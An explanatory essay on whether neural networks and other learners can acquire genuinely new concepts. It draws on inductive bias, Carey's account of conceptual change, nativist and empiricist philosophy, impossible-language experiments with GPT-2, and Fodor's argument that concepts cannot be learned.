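# Can Learning Systems Acquire New Concepts, or Does Their Architecture Set the Limit?

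## What would count as a genuinely new concept?

A concept is a unit of thought that lets a mind treat many different things as cases of one kind. Someone who has the concept *dog* can tell dogs from foxes, expects an unfamiliar dog to bark, and can reason about what dogs in general need. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about where concepts come from, and psychologists later studied the question through experiments with children. AI researchers now ask a version of it about machines: can a learning system acquire concepts that were not available to it at the start, or does its design fix in advance everything it can think?

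Researchers disagree even about how to define "concept". *What we mean when we say semantic*, a multidisciplinary glossary, includes an objection from Bedny that its entry for the word appears to assume people learn concepts largely through the senses. This report takes no side on that point and defines a concept, in machines or people, as a reusable internal representation that sorts cases into a category and is used in prediction or reasoning. A lookup table of ten thousand photographs labeled "dog" sorts those photographs correctly but isn't a concept, because it can't be used to classify a new photograph.

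Most of the machines in question are neural networks, which are long calculations made of small, similar steps. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to later units. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first. During training, a program gives the network an example and measures how far its answer is from the right one. This measure is called the loss. The program then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with many more examples. If a network has concepts at all, they are somewhere in its activations, the numbers its units pass along for a given input.

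Training changes only the weights. The architecture (the layers, the connections and the input format) stays as designed. Current language models, for instance, use the transformer architecture, in which each position in a sequence uses information from other positions through a mechanism called attention.

Three more terms describe what a learner can and cannot learn. Its hypothesis space is the set of all rules or functions it could end up with. The expressive power of a representational system is everything the system can represent, whether or not the learner ever learns it. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. Every learner needs some inductive bias, so the term does not imply a defect.

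### Why a learner needs a bias

Tom Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that a learner with no bias cannot generalise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the toy example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright, and whether it reeks. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible bowls. A category is any selection from the eight, and since each bowl is either in or out, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible categories.

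Suppose the learner has tasted five of the eight bowls and regards all 256 categories as equally good candidates for "tasty". The five results eliminate every category that disagrees with any of them. The remaining categories cover every possible combination of the other three bowls, so there are 2³ = 8 of them. Each untasted bowl is in four of these categories and outside the other four, so the learner remembers the five results but has no basis for predicting the rest. Tasting a sixth bowl would settle only that bowl. Four categories would remain, and each of the last two bowls would be in two of them.

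A learner restricted to conjunctions, such as "hot and bright" or "hot and not reeking", can represent 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 non-empty categories, because a conjunction can require each of the three features, require its absence or ignore it. The table shows the same five bowls in two possible worlds.

| Bowl | Tasty means "hot and not reeking" | Tasty means "hot or reeking, but not both" |
|---|---|---|
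| hot, bright, not reeking | tasty | tasty |
| hot, dull, not reeking | tasty | tasty |
| cold, bright, not reeking | not tasty | not tasty |
| hot, bright, reeking | not tasty | not tasty |
| cold, dull, reeking | not tasty | tasty |

After the first four bowls, only one conjunction remains, "hot and not reeking". If that is the true rule, the learner has the right answer for every bowl it hasn't tried, and the restriction to conjunctions is what lets it generalise. If the true rule is instead "one feature or the other but not both", the fifth bowl eliminates the last candidate. The online AI textbook artint.info notes how easily a learner of this kind runs out of hypotheses. More data cannot help, because the true rule was never among the 27 candidates.

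In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer turned this kind of reasoning into the no-free-lunch theorems. These show that if every possible way of labeling the cases gets equal weight, every learning algorithm does, on average, exactly as well as guessing on the cases it has not seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with three mornings of oatmeal, each either tasty or not, and a learner that predicts each morning from the ones before. Of the eight possible histories, any prediction method gets one completely right and one completely wrong, makes one mistake in three, and makes two mistakes in the remaining three. This is true even of a method that always bets against the pattern so far.

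Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's interpretation of the no-free-lunch theorem, that all algorithms are equivalent on average, and their objection looks right. Giving every possible labelling equal weight assumes that the cases already seen carry no information about the rest, which would make learning impossible. They keep a weaker claim, that every algorithm drawing conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another does well. No such algorithm is a universal learner, but some may still be very good in the world as it is. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it.

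A bias can also favour some functions without excluding any. Programs that learn decision trees, an example from artint.info, can represent every yes/no function but favour small trees over large ones. Neural networks turn out to resemble them. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) scaled the toy problem up to seven yes/no features, which gives 128 possible inputs. They trained networks on 64 of these and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test half, as Mitchell's argument implies.

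Their network could represent any of those functions, but with random weights, before any training, it computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones. After training, it generalised well when the target function was simple and poorly when it was very complex. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakened the preference for simplicity and made generalisation on the simpler targets significantly worse. These are small networks on an artificial problem, but they show that an architecture can limit a learner in two separate ways, by being unable to represent a function or by making training unlikely to reach it.

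### Changing a belief and changing a concept

The conjunction learner that has run out of hypotheses needs different categories, and people sometimes seem to have acquired different categories. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, distinguishes holding different beliefs from having different concepts. Someone who learns that a town has 40,000 inhabitants rather than 30,000 has revised a belief but kept the same categories (town, inhabitant, number). Conceptual change alters the categories themselves, and the standard examples come from the history of science.

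In 1772, when Antoine Lavoisier began to form his views, the dominant theory in chemistry held that burning things gave off a "principle" called phlogiston. By 1789 the vast majority of chemists had switched to his theory that burning things take in oxygen. These dates come from the philosopher Paul Thagard, quoted in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. If the two theories differed only in that reversal, a modern chemist could translate an old treatise sentence by sentence and mark the false ones.

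The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that no such translation exists, and Carey explains why. The phrase "dephlogisticated air" refers in some passages to oxygen and in others to air enriched with oxygen. A translator who substitutes whichever fits will get the references right, but the text as a whole will make no sense, because Joseph Priestley used one term in the belief that all dephlogisticated substances shared an essential property. The translator could instead keep the old term and explain it, but the explanation would need "principle" and "element" in their old senses. The theory defines these terms through one another, and modern chemistry has no counterpart to "principle". A reader who follows the explanation has therefore learned the old language rather than read a translation of it. Kuhn called this relation between two theories local incommensurability. It is local because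 most of the vocabulary carries over unchanged, which is also why historians can learn the old language.

Edward (2022), in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*, objects to Carey's use of phlogiston to show that scientific languages can resist translation. The heat and temperature case is more useful anyway, because Carey says what evidence would decide it.

Heat and temperature are different sorts of quantity. Two cups of water together contain the sum of the heat in each, but their temperatures don't add. Mixing a cup at 80 °F with a cup at 100 °F gives water at 90 °F, not 180 °F. The experimenters of the Accademia del Cimento, founded in Florence in 1657, were the first group to study thermal phenomena systematically. The Whipple Museum's *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales* reports that the thermometers from one of their workshops agreed remarkably well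 with each other, but the experimenters had a single notion, "degree of heat", for both quantities.

The Florentines' use of one word for both heat and temperature proves little by itself. They might have had one of the two concepts and lacked the other, or had both but falsely believed that heat and temperature always rise and fall together, so that one could stand in for the other. To rule these out, Carey and her colleague Marianne Wiser examined how the Florentines used the notion in their theory. Their "degree of heat" had the causal strength of heat and the intensity of temperature. Unlike Joseph Black in the next century, the Florentines never measured the two separately or looked for a relation between them. They related this one variable to mechanical effects. A modern reader can see that it sometimes meant temperature and sometimes amount of heat, and no theory after Black uses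 such a notion.

Conceptual change differs from ordinary refinement in that the old concept does not survive as a broader category covering the new ones. A two-year-old who does not distinguish collies from poodles will learn to, and the concept *dog* will still cover both. No such concept covers heat and temperature once a learner has separated them. Conceptual change can also bring things that used to belong to different kinds into one category. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, gives the example of children who come to see stars, planets, the sun and the earth as celestial bodies.

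### Four grades of novelty

"New concept" can therefore mean several things, and people arguing about whether machines acquire new concepts can easily misunderstand each other if they have different meanings in mind. Most of these meanings fall into four grades, from least to most demanding.

1. The learner gives more weight to a hypothesis it already had. The conjunction learner does this when it settles on "hot and not reeking". Its beliefs change and its categories do not.

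2. The learner combines old concepts in a new way. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, offers a cow with pink zebra stripes, which anyone can imagine who has the concepts of cow, pink and zebra. The supply of such combinations has no limit, but none of them is a primitive concept, meaning one that is not built out of other concepts the same learner has.

3. The learner gains a unit that makes formerly unmanageable thoughts manageable. Parab's example is addition: once a learner has a name for the whole procedure, it can call on the procedure without going through the parts. Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Take a language of two symbols and a concept that needs ten of them. A thought that uses the concept twice is 20 symbols long, and a learner that tries every string of that length has about a million to get through. Give the concept a symbol of its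 own and the same thought is one of nine two-symbol strings. The learner could have spelled it out before, in principle. In practice it would probably never have got there.

4. The learner gains expressive power and can represent something that no combination of its earlier concepts could. For the conjunction learner this would mean acquiring "or". Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues that children go through such a change with fractions. A child for whom "number" means the counting numbers cannot represent one-half as a number, and adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers will not produce the missing idea of division.

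The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can never achieve the fourth grade, and Carey (2014) claims to have answered him. The historical cases do not fit the scale perfectly. Chemists after Black could say things that the Florentines could not, which is a gain in expressive power, but the Florentines' "degree of heat" has no equivalent in the later theory. Carey therefore treats greater expressive power and incommensurability as distinct kinds of break.

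Concepts also differ in whom they are new to. A concept may be new only to the learner, as fractions are to every child who first meets them. It may be absent from a system's training data, though some people already have it. Or it may be new to humanity. This distinction is independent of the four grades. A cow with pink zebra stripes and two extra tails may well be new to humanity, but the concept is easy to form. A child who grasps one-half has made a much larger advance, even though millions of people have done so before. A claim that a machine has "formed a new concept" can be assessed only if it specifies both the grade of the concept and whom it is new to.

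### How to tell whether a network has a concept

Showing that a network has acquired a new concept also requires evidence that it has the concept at all. Fluent use of a term is not enough, since a collection of separate habits could produce it. Researchers rely on three kinds of test.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations. If a probe can recover the board position from a network that has seen only lists of moves, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, point out that probes may recover many different descriptions of the situation from the same activations and cannot show which of them the network uses. The result also depends on how the researcher describes the concept. For the board game Othello, earlier work found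 that a probe for the ordinary board and a probe for a board that flips according to whose turn it is gave different results on the same kind of network.

In an intervention, researchers alter the activations that seem to carry the concept and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, if they edit a network's apparent record of one square on a game board, the moves it proposes should fit the edited board. Unlike a probe alone, this can provide evidence that the network uses the representation. But an edit may also disturb other things or push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and success on one task does not show that the representation can be reused on another.

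Transfer tests check directly whether a network has acquired a concept. The researcher gives the network a little data from a new task that depends on the concept and looks at how it extrapolates. Vafa and colleagues favour this approach because it uses the network's behaviour to test for a world model, an internal account of the states of its environment and how they change. They found that a network can predict planetary orbits well and still fail such a test.

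Failure at transfer is harder to interpret than success. Carey argues that infants may have a concept but lack some other ability that the task requires. Between 7 and 12 months, they search for a hidden toy where they found it before, even when they have just seen it hidden somewhere else. She attributes this error at least partly to immature control over their own actions. A network may also fail because of how researchers adapted it to the new task. Success is ambiguous too, because the extra training may have taught the network the concept that the test was meant to detect.

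A concept that is new to humanity is even harder to test for, because someone has to label examples to train a probe, and has to know what the concept implies to judge an intervention or devise a transfer task. A Florentine experimenter could have labelled cups of water by thermometer reading, but not by quantity of heat as distinct from temperature.

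## Does new knowledge come from experience or from what the learner brings to it?

In the *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Plato asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates answers by drawing a square with sides of two feet and asking a slave boy who has never studied geometry to find the side of a square with twice the area. The boy suggests doubling the side, which gives 16 square feet instead of 8, and then tries three feet, which gives 9. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and cuts each in half with a diagonal, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square. This square contains half of each original square, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8, and the boy agrees that the diagonal is the side he wanted. Socrates concludes that the boy has recollected something his soul knew before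 birth.

The boy can see for himself why his first two answers fail, even though Socrates asks leading questions. Rationalists, who hold that some concepts or knowledge come from the mind itself, take cases like this as evidence. Recollection explains the boy's insight poorly, since the soul would have had to learn geometry earlier.

John Locke attacked innate knowledge in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He argued that if people were born with principles such as "the same thing cannot both be and not be", small children would know them, and they don't. He compared the newborn mind to white paper and held that all its ideas come from sensation or from reflection, the mind's awareness of its own operations. In his account, the mind can repeat, compare and combine simple ideas without limit but can't invent a new simple one. Locke therefore allowed the second grade of novelty,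 new combinations, and ruled out any primitive concept that experience had not supplied. He didn't deny that the powers of comparing and combining are innate.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, his word for a sensation or feeling. He then gave a counterexample in which a man who has seen every shade of blue except one is shown all the others in order from darkest to lightest. Hume thought the man would notice the gap and could imagine the missing shade, but he considered the case too unusual to justify changing the rule.

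What the learner brings matters more than Hume allowed, because the way a learner stores its experience can supply content that the experience lacked. For example, a network that represents brightness as a number between 0 and 1 can represent 0.4 even if it has received only 0.3 and 0.5, but that scale gives it no way to represent a smell.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied to Locke in his *New Essays*, written around 1704 but not published until 1765. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to uncover the figure, and could carve something else, but the block favours that shape. For Leibniz, innate ideas are inclinations like this rather than finished thoughts, which also answers Locke's objection that children are unaware of them. Of all the historical accounts, this is the closest to an inductive bias. Leibniz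 added that the senses provide only instances, and no number of instances can show that a truth of arithmetic must hold.

Immanuel Kant started from a problem raised by Hume. We see one billiard ball move and then another, but we never see anything that makes the second movement necessary, so the idea of a cause doesn't seem to copy any impression. Hume traced the idea to habit. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that a mind without the concept of cause could not experience an objective world at all. We can look at a house's roof or its door first, but when we watch a ship drift downstream, we must see it upstream first. To treat that order as belonging to the ship and not to our glances, we must already think of events as following one another by a rule. Kant called such concepts categories, and held that experience can't supply them because it depends on them. His argument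 is about what experience requires, and it doesn't explain how an infant's brain comes to meet that requirement.

Locke's rejection of innate ideas prevailed for a long time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, philosophers came to regard belief in innateness as backward, until Noam Chomsky revived it in the 1960s with arguments from linguistics.

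### What the two sides dispute now

Nobody now defends the view that the mind starts as a completely blank slate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* points out that even behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and punishment, requires that creatures find some things rewarding before they have learned anything. *Evolutionary Nativism and A Priori Knowledge*, a chapter of *Human Knowledge and Human Nature*, argues that empiricists can accept innate knowledge produced by evolution and remain empiricists.

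Nativists (the modern rationalists) and empiricists disagree about how specialised people's unlearned concepts and mechanisms are. A mechanism is domain-specific if it serves one subject matter, such as faces, number or grammar, and domain-general if it serves many. Nativists think that people start with many domain-specific concepts, or with domain-specific mechanisms for acquiring them. Empiricists think that people acquire most concepts through a few domain-general mechanisms.

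Margolis and Laurence argued in *In Defense of Nativism* that neither nativism nor empiricism deserves to be the default view, and that the existing evidence favours nativism. They develop the case at length in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024). By contrast, Cameron Buckner argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) that the achievements of neural networks vindicate a moderate empiricism. His version allows a good deal of built-in structure, including general faculties such as memory, attention and imagination, but not built-in knowledge of particular subjects.

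The nativists' best evidence comes from infants. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) cites findings that fetuses late in pregnancy respond differently to upright and inverted faces, and that newborn chicks can recognise faces. Such results make it hard to believe that a general learner acquired everything from scratch. But they don't establish how much is innate, and a bias towards face-like patterns is much less than an innate concept of a person.

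### Conjecture and criticism

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Karl Popper argued, against both traditions, that people and animals guess first, then use experience to eliminate the guesses that fail. He thought observation needs a question or an expectation before it can start. To show this, he used to tell his students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Some expectations are inborn, but these can also be false, so being innate gives them no special authority.

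In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch argued that extrapolating from past data can't produce explanations, and that a general artificial intelligence will need a way to create them which nobody yet understands. As an example, he noted that he had seen thousands of dates in years beginning with "19" and none beginning with "20", yet the change in the year 2000 didn't surprise him because he understood the calendar. The example shows that a learner that expects whatever it has seen most often would fail, but it doesn't rule out one that can represent the rule for counting years and prefers it as the simpler account of the data.

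Popper and Deutsch don't explain where the conjectures come from. Popper left that question to psychology, and Deutsch acknowledges that the creative step remains unexplained. Charles Peirce called that step abduction, but the name doesn't explain how it works. Testing alone can't account for new knowledge, because far too many wrong guesses can survive it, as they did in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues.

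Deutsch would answer that criticism goes beyond testing, because a good explanation must also be hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. That standard is sensible, but it is an inductive bias. A learner also needs a language for stating its guesses, and Fodor's argument against the fourth grade of novelty starts from that need. Conjecture and criticism describes well what happens to an idea once someone has it, but the learner must still bring something to the process.

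### What AlphaZero's designers built in

Researchers can list what a machine had before it began learning, which they cannot do for an infant. Robert Long (2024) observes in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* that the dispute used to concern human and animal minds and now arises when people build artificial systems.

The best-known test case came from the company DeepMind. In 2017 its researchers announced that AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games to learn from, "starting *tabula rasa*". AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi. Marcus went through the design and found a good deal on the slate already:

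- The programmers supplied the rules and the structure of the board.
- They supplied Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how they turn out.
- The network's convolutional layers apply the same small pattern detector at every point of the board, so it doesn't have to learn a pattern again for each location.
- AlphaGo Zero's training exploited the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when someone rotates or reflects the board. The designers left this out for chess, where it would be false.

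Marcus summarises his view as cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A real blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to it. AlphaZero meets neither condition. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games came closer, since it received only the pixels, the score and the available joystick moves, with no rules and no tree search. Marcus infers that AlphaZero's strength at Go comes partly from the extra structure. He also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and didn't report that it failed, but he offers no evidence for this.

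Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (the method of learning from reward that AlphaZero uses), draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made early progress by building in their own understanding of the subject. General methods that could exploit more computing power later overtook their systems. He singles out two such methods, search and learning, and concludes that designers should build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

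Marcus therefore counts tree search as innate machinery, while Sutton counts it as a general method, so part of their disagreement is about classification. It helps to sort the built-in components by how specialised they are. The rules of Go are domain-specific, whereas tree search works for many games and planning problems, and convolution works for almost anything on a grid. The history Sutton recounts is evidence against building in domain-specific knowledge, but it gives little reason to reject tree search or convolution, and he accepts convolution himself.

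Later work gave Sutton's view some support. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go while learning its own model of how each game works, and the same algorithm also played Atari games. Marcus had expected that covering both kinds of game would take more innate machinery. But MuZero kept AlphaZero's built-in tree search, and Sutton's argument about which methods have worked best as computers got faster doesn't show that a learner can do without a bias.

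### Training networks on impossible languages

Nativists have made their strongest claims about language, and researchers have tested one of these claims on neural networks. Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar that restricts the languages they can learn. Human grammars work on phrases nested inside phrases. No known language has a rule such as "put the plural marker four words after the verb", which requires counting. In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, we would learn little about how children acquire language by studying such programs.

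Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by creating impossible languages out of English. They started with a collection of about 100 million words, chosen to approximate what a child hears, and rewrote every sentence according to a fixed procedure. There were twelve impossible languages and three controls:

| Family | What happens to each English sentence | Control |
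|---|---|---|
| Shuffles (8 languages) | The word pieces change order: at random, in a fixed order for each sentence length, within small windows, or with even-numbered pieces before odd-numbered ones | Plain English |
| Reversals (2) | All of the sentence, or everything after a randomly placed marker, runs backwards | English with the same marker |
| Hops (2) | A singular or plural marker comes four words, or four word pieces, after the verb | The marker comes directly after the verb |

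For each language, the researchers trained five copies of GPT-2 small, a 2019 transformer, for 3,000 steps, each from different random starting weights. They measured perplexity on 10,000 unseen sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the network chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

Clear differences appeared after about 500 steps. Random shuffling was hardest to learn, followed by the shuffles that depend on sentence length. Shuffling within windows of three pieces was almost as easy to learn as plain English, although English remained easier throughout. The reversed languages were even closer to their control, and the hop languages differed very little from one another.

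Kallini and colleagues looked more closely at the counting rules because linguists care most about them. They measured surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the marker at the correct place. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit of surprisal, and 1/8 gives three. The control had the lowest surprisal throughout training. The networks did learn to count, but less well than they learned the control, and they counted word pieces, the units they process, better than words.

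In a last experiment, the researchers ran a network on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its activations with those from the plural version, and checked whether it now gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one. All three kinds of network passed number information in the same way, from the subject's position in the early layers to the position just before the marker. The control reached nearly 100% on this test sooner than the others, after about 1,500 steps. By the intervention standard, these networks represent and use grammatical number, even under a rule that no human language has.

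### Are the networks' biases about language?

The result has not held up consistently. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the comparison with nine languages and six kinds of scrambling. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance (*p* = 0.892). Swapping the first and third words of every sentence often made a language slightly easier. Russian and Italian, scrambled or not, were harder than every version of the other seven languages. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, also compared several languages but found a soft preference for real ones. Perplexity separated real from unreal languages with a score of 0.75, well short of perfect.

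Some of the conflict may come from noise. Ziv and colleagues report about an hour per training run and 81 hours in total for 81 datasets, which suggests they trained once on each dataset, whereas Kallini and colleagues did five runs. When two learning curves almost coincide, a different random start could easily reverse their order. Ziv and colleagues also prepared the text differently and admit that such choices might affect the results. They reasonably add that a preference deep enough to explain why some languages don't exist shouldn't depend on how the text is prepared.

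Even a reliable gap might have nothing to do with grammar. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that a random shuffle has no word order to learn, and that a different shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. Any learner would struggle with those. They give more weight to the finding that networks learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which a learner with human biases should not do. The objection in Hunter's (2024) title, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, applies directly to the hop languages. A marker directly after the verb is also at a fixed distance from it, zero, so the experiment compares a short count with a longer one. A better test would compare counting with a rule that requires finding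 the end of a phrase.

The argument also needs firmer evidence about humans than we have. Leivada, Montero and colleagues note in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) that linguists still have no solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites brain imaging in which impossible rules engaged the language areas differently from possible ones. But Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that people in one of those studies learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. If adults can do this, a network's success at it doesn't show that its biases are unlike human ones, though adults may be using general puzzle-solving that infants lack.

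Futrell and Mahowald, who also worked on the 2024 experiment, claim that networks have soft biases that happen to suit language, some of them useful for many other tasks. They don't claim that networks share all human biases. Their main candidate is a preference for information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling destroys this locality and a full reversal mostly preserves it, which fits the order of difficulty that Kallini and colleagues found.

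McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated locality by inventing languages with six symbols. Some of these languages alternate between two independent sequences, one symbol from each, so a symbol's neighbour carries no information about it but the symbol two places back does. With nine sequences, the useful symbol is nine places back. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on all of these languages, and also on control languages in which the same sequences followed one another whole. It took longer to learn the interleaved languages, and the delay grew with the distance to the useful symbol.

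So the locality bias affected how soon the network learned a language but did not prevent it from learning any of them. The bias may not come from the transformer architecture itself. DeBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides, learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls. The two networks differ in other ways, but predicting text from left to right is a plausible cause of the bias.

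Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, linguists in the same exchange, object that every learner's hypothesis space sets a hard limit on what it can learn, and that biases tied to one architecture are domain-specific. Futrell and Mahowald answer that using "domain-specific" this way would make every learner domain-specific. The transformer's biases don't confine it to language. Futrell and Mahowald also argue that, for large networks, the limits of the hypothesis space explain less about what gets learned than the preferences within it. They seem right on both points, which is why the oatmeal-tasting conjunction learner is a poor model of a transformer.

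Still, a general-purpose design can suit some subjects better than others. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the function that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. They trained that function on one dataset, along with a second function in the attention layers. Then they discarded the weights, froze the two functions and trained a new network on another dataset, so only 128 numbers carried over. Across more than 6,000 small networks, functions tuned to a dataset improved learning on all seven datasets tried. Functions tuned to ordinary prose worked well for computer code and about as well as the standard design for mathematics, but those tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard design on prose. The benefit disappeared when the researchers tuned the functions on text with its word pieces scrambled,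 so the benefit depended on the text's structure and not just its vocabulary.

Those numbers were fixed in the second network, but an earlier round of learning had produced them. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that a language model already trained on a great deal of text brings quite different biases to its next task than a network with random weights. Marcus objects to saying that evolution did the same for infants and that everything is therefore learned in the end, because this stretches "learning" to cover whatever either side ever believed in. The difference in how much data humans and language models need also suggests that the distinction still matters. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner needs 10 to 100 million words, while large language models need trillions and are much less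 capable when trained on only as much text as a human gets.

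## Must a learner already have a concept in order to learn it?

Jerry Fodor argued that nobody ever learns a new concept, because a learner needs a language in which to state its guesses. Most philosophers and psychologists find the conclusion absurd, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) describe a laboratory task that Fodor used as an illustration. An experimenter shows someone cards with coloured shapes, asks whether each card is "flurg", an invented word, and tells her after each answer whether she was right. She might first guess that "flurg" means *circle*, then learn that a red circle isn't flurg, and after more cards settle on *green*. She now sorts every card correctly, and psychologists would say that she has learned a concept. But she needed the concept *green* to test the guess "flurg things are green",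 or even to notice that a card was green, so what she has learned is which of her concepts the experimenter had in mind.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about which things fall under it and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can test only the hypotheses that it can represent.
3. The correct hypothesis has to express the very concept that the learner is trying to learn.
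4. The learner therefore had the concept available before the learning began.

If this is right, the flurg task produces only the first grade of novelty: it shifts the subject's confidence among hypotheses they already had. Fodor called this belief fixation.

Most of the later dispute concerns step 1. Fodor allowed that someone might acquire a concept from a blow to the head, a drug or brain surgery. He didn't count these as learning, because the cause has no connection with what the concept is about. He held that in learning, experience has to supply evidence, and he could think of no way to use evidence except to test hypotheses.

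### Three versions of the argument

Fodor drew different conclusions at different times. The psychologists Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, separate three versions.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor concluded that learning does not extend a learner's expressive power, the range of things the learner can represent. If a new concept is a combination of old ones, the learner could already express it. If it is primitive, no hypothesis stated in the old concepts can express it, so the learner can never test the right hypothesis. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python. People write new Python programs every day, but none of them extends what the language can express. This version of the argument rules out only the fourth grade of novelty.

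In a 1981 paper, Fodor also argued that nearly all single words express primitive concepts, because nobody can define them, whereas a phrase like "big black cat" expresses a combination. One of his examples was the verb "to paint". It can't mean "cover with paint", since an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint without painting them. Requiring an agent doesn't help, because someone who kicks over a bucket hasn't painted her shoes. Requiring the agent to cover the surface on purpose isn't enough either. Michelangelo did that to the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but Fodor said that he was painting a picture on the ceiling and not painting the ceiling. Requiring that covering the surface be the agent's main purpose at that moment also fails, because Michelangelo would then have painted his brush whenever he dipped it. Laurence and Margolis suspect that some of the descriptions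 Fodor rejected may be odd to say but not false.

Fodor also denied that concepts could be prototypes (summaries of typical features), because prototypes don't combine the way thoughts do. For example, the typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but the typical pet fish is a goldfish.

If most word-sized concepts are primitive and nobody can learn a primitive, most of them must be innate. Adults know at least 60,000 words, so on this view they have at least that many innate concepts, including *carburetor*. Fodor proposed that experience triggers a concept, switching it on without providing evidence for it, so he didn't mean that babies think about carburetors. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf objects that a trigger can be arbitrary, so it would be an accident that people acquire *tiger* from tigers, pictures of tigers and lessons about tigers.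 Fodor ended the 1981 paper by admitting that he wasn't convinced.

In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor thought he no longer needed the claim about definitions. He argued that to learn *green or triangular*, someone has to test the hypothesis that the things in question are the green or triangular ones, and anyone who can think that already has the concept. He concluded that people can't learn complex concepts either, and that learning cannot produce even the second grade of novelty. He also stopped inferring that unlearned concepts are innate. He suggested that people learn a stereotype from experience, and that a purely biological process then takes the brain from the stereotype to a concept, perhaps in the way a ball settles into the nearest hollow.

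### Weights as hypotheses

The argument also applies to neural networks, although they don't represent hypotheses in sentence-like form. As Rule and Piantadosi explain, a network's structure defines a space of possible weight settings, and each setting is one way of turning inputs into outputs. Training moves the network from one setting to another without adding any to the space. If a network has 100 weights and each can take 1,000 values, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ possible settings both before and after training. Some designs add units as they learn, but a rule written in advance determines when to add them, so the range of networks the procedure could produce is also fixed.

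Alan Turing noticed the same puzzle in 1950. In a passage that Rule and Piantadosi quote, he asked, "How can the rules of operation of the machine change?", since those rules should completely describe how the machine will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes rules "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a neural network, these temporary rules are the weights, which change during learning while the architecture and the training program stay fixed.

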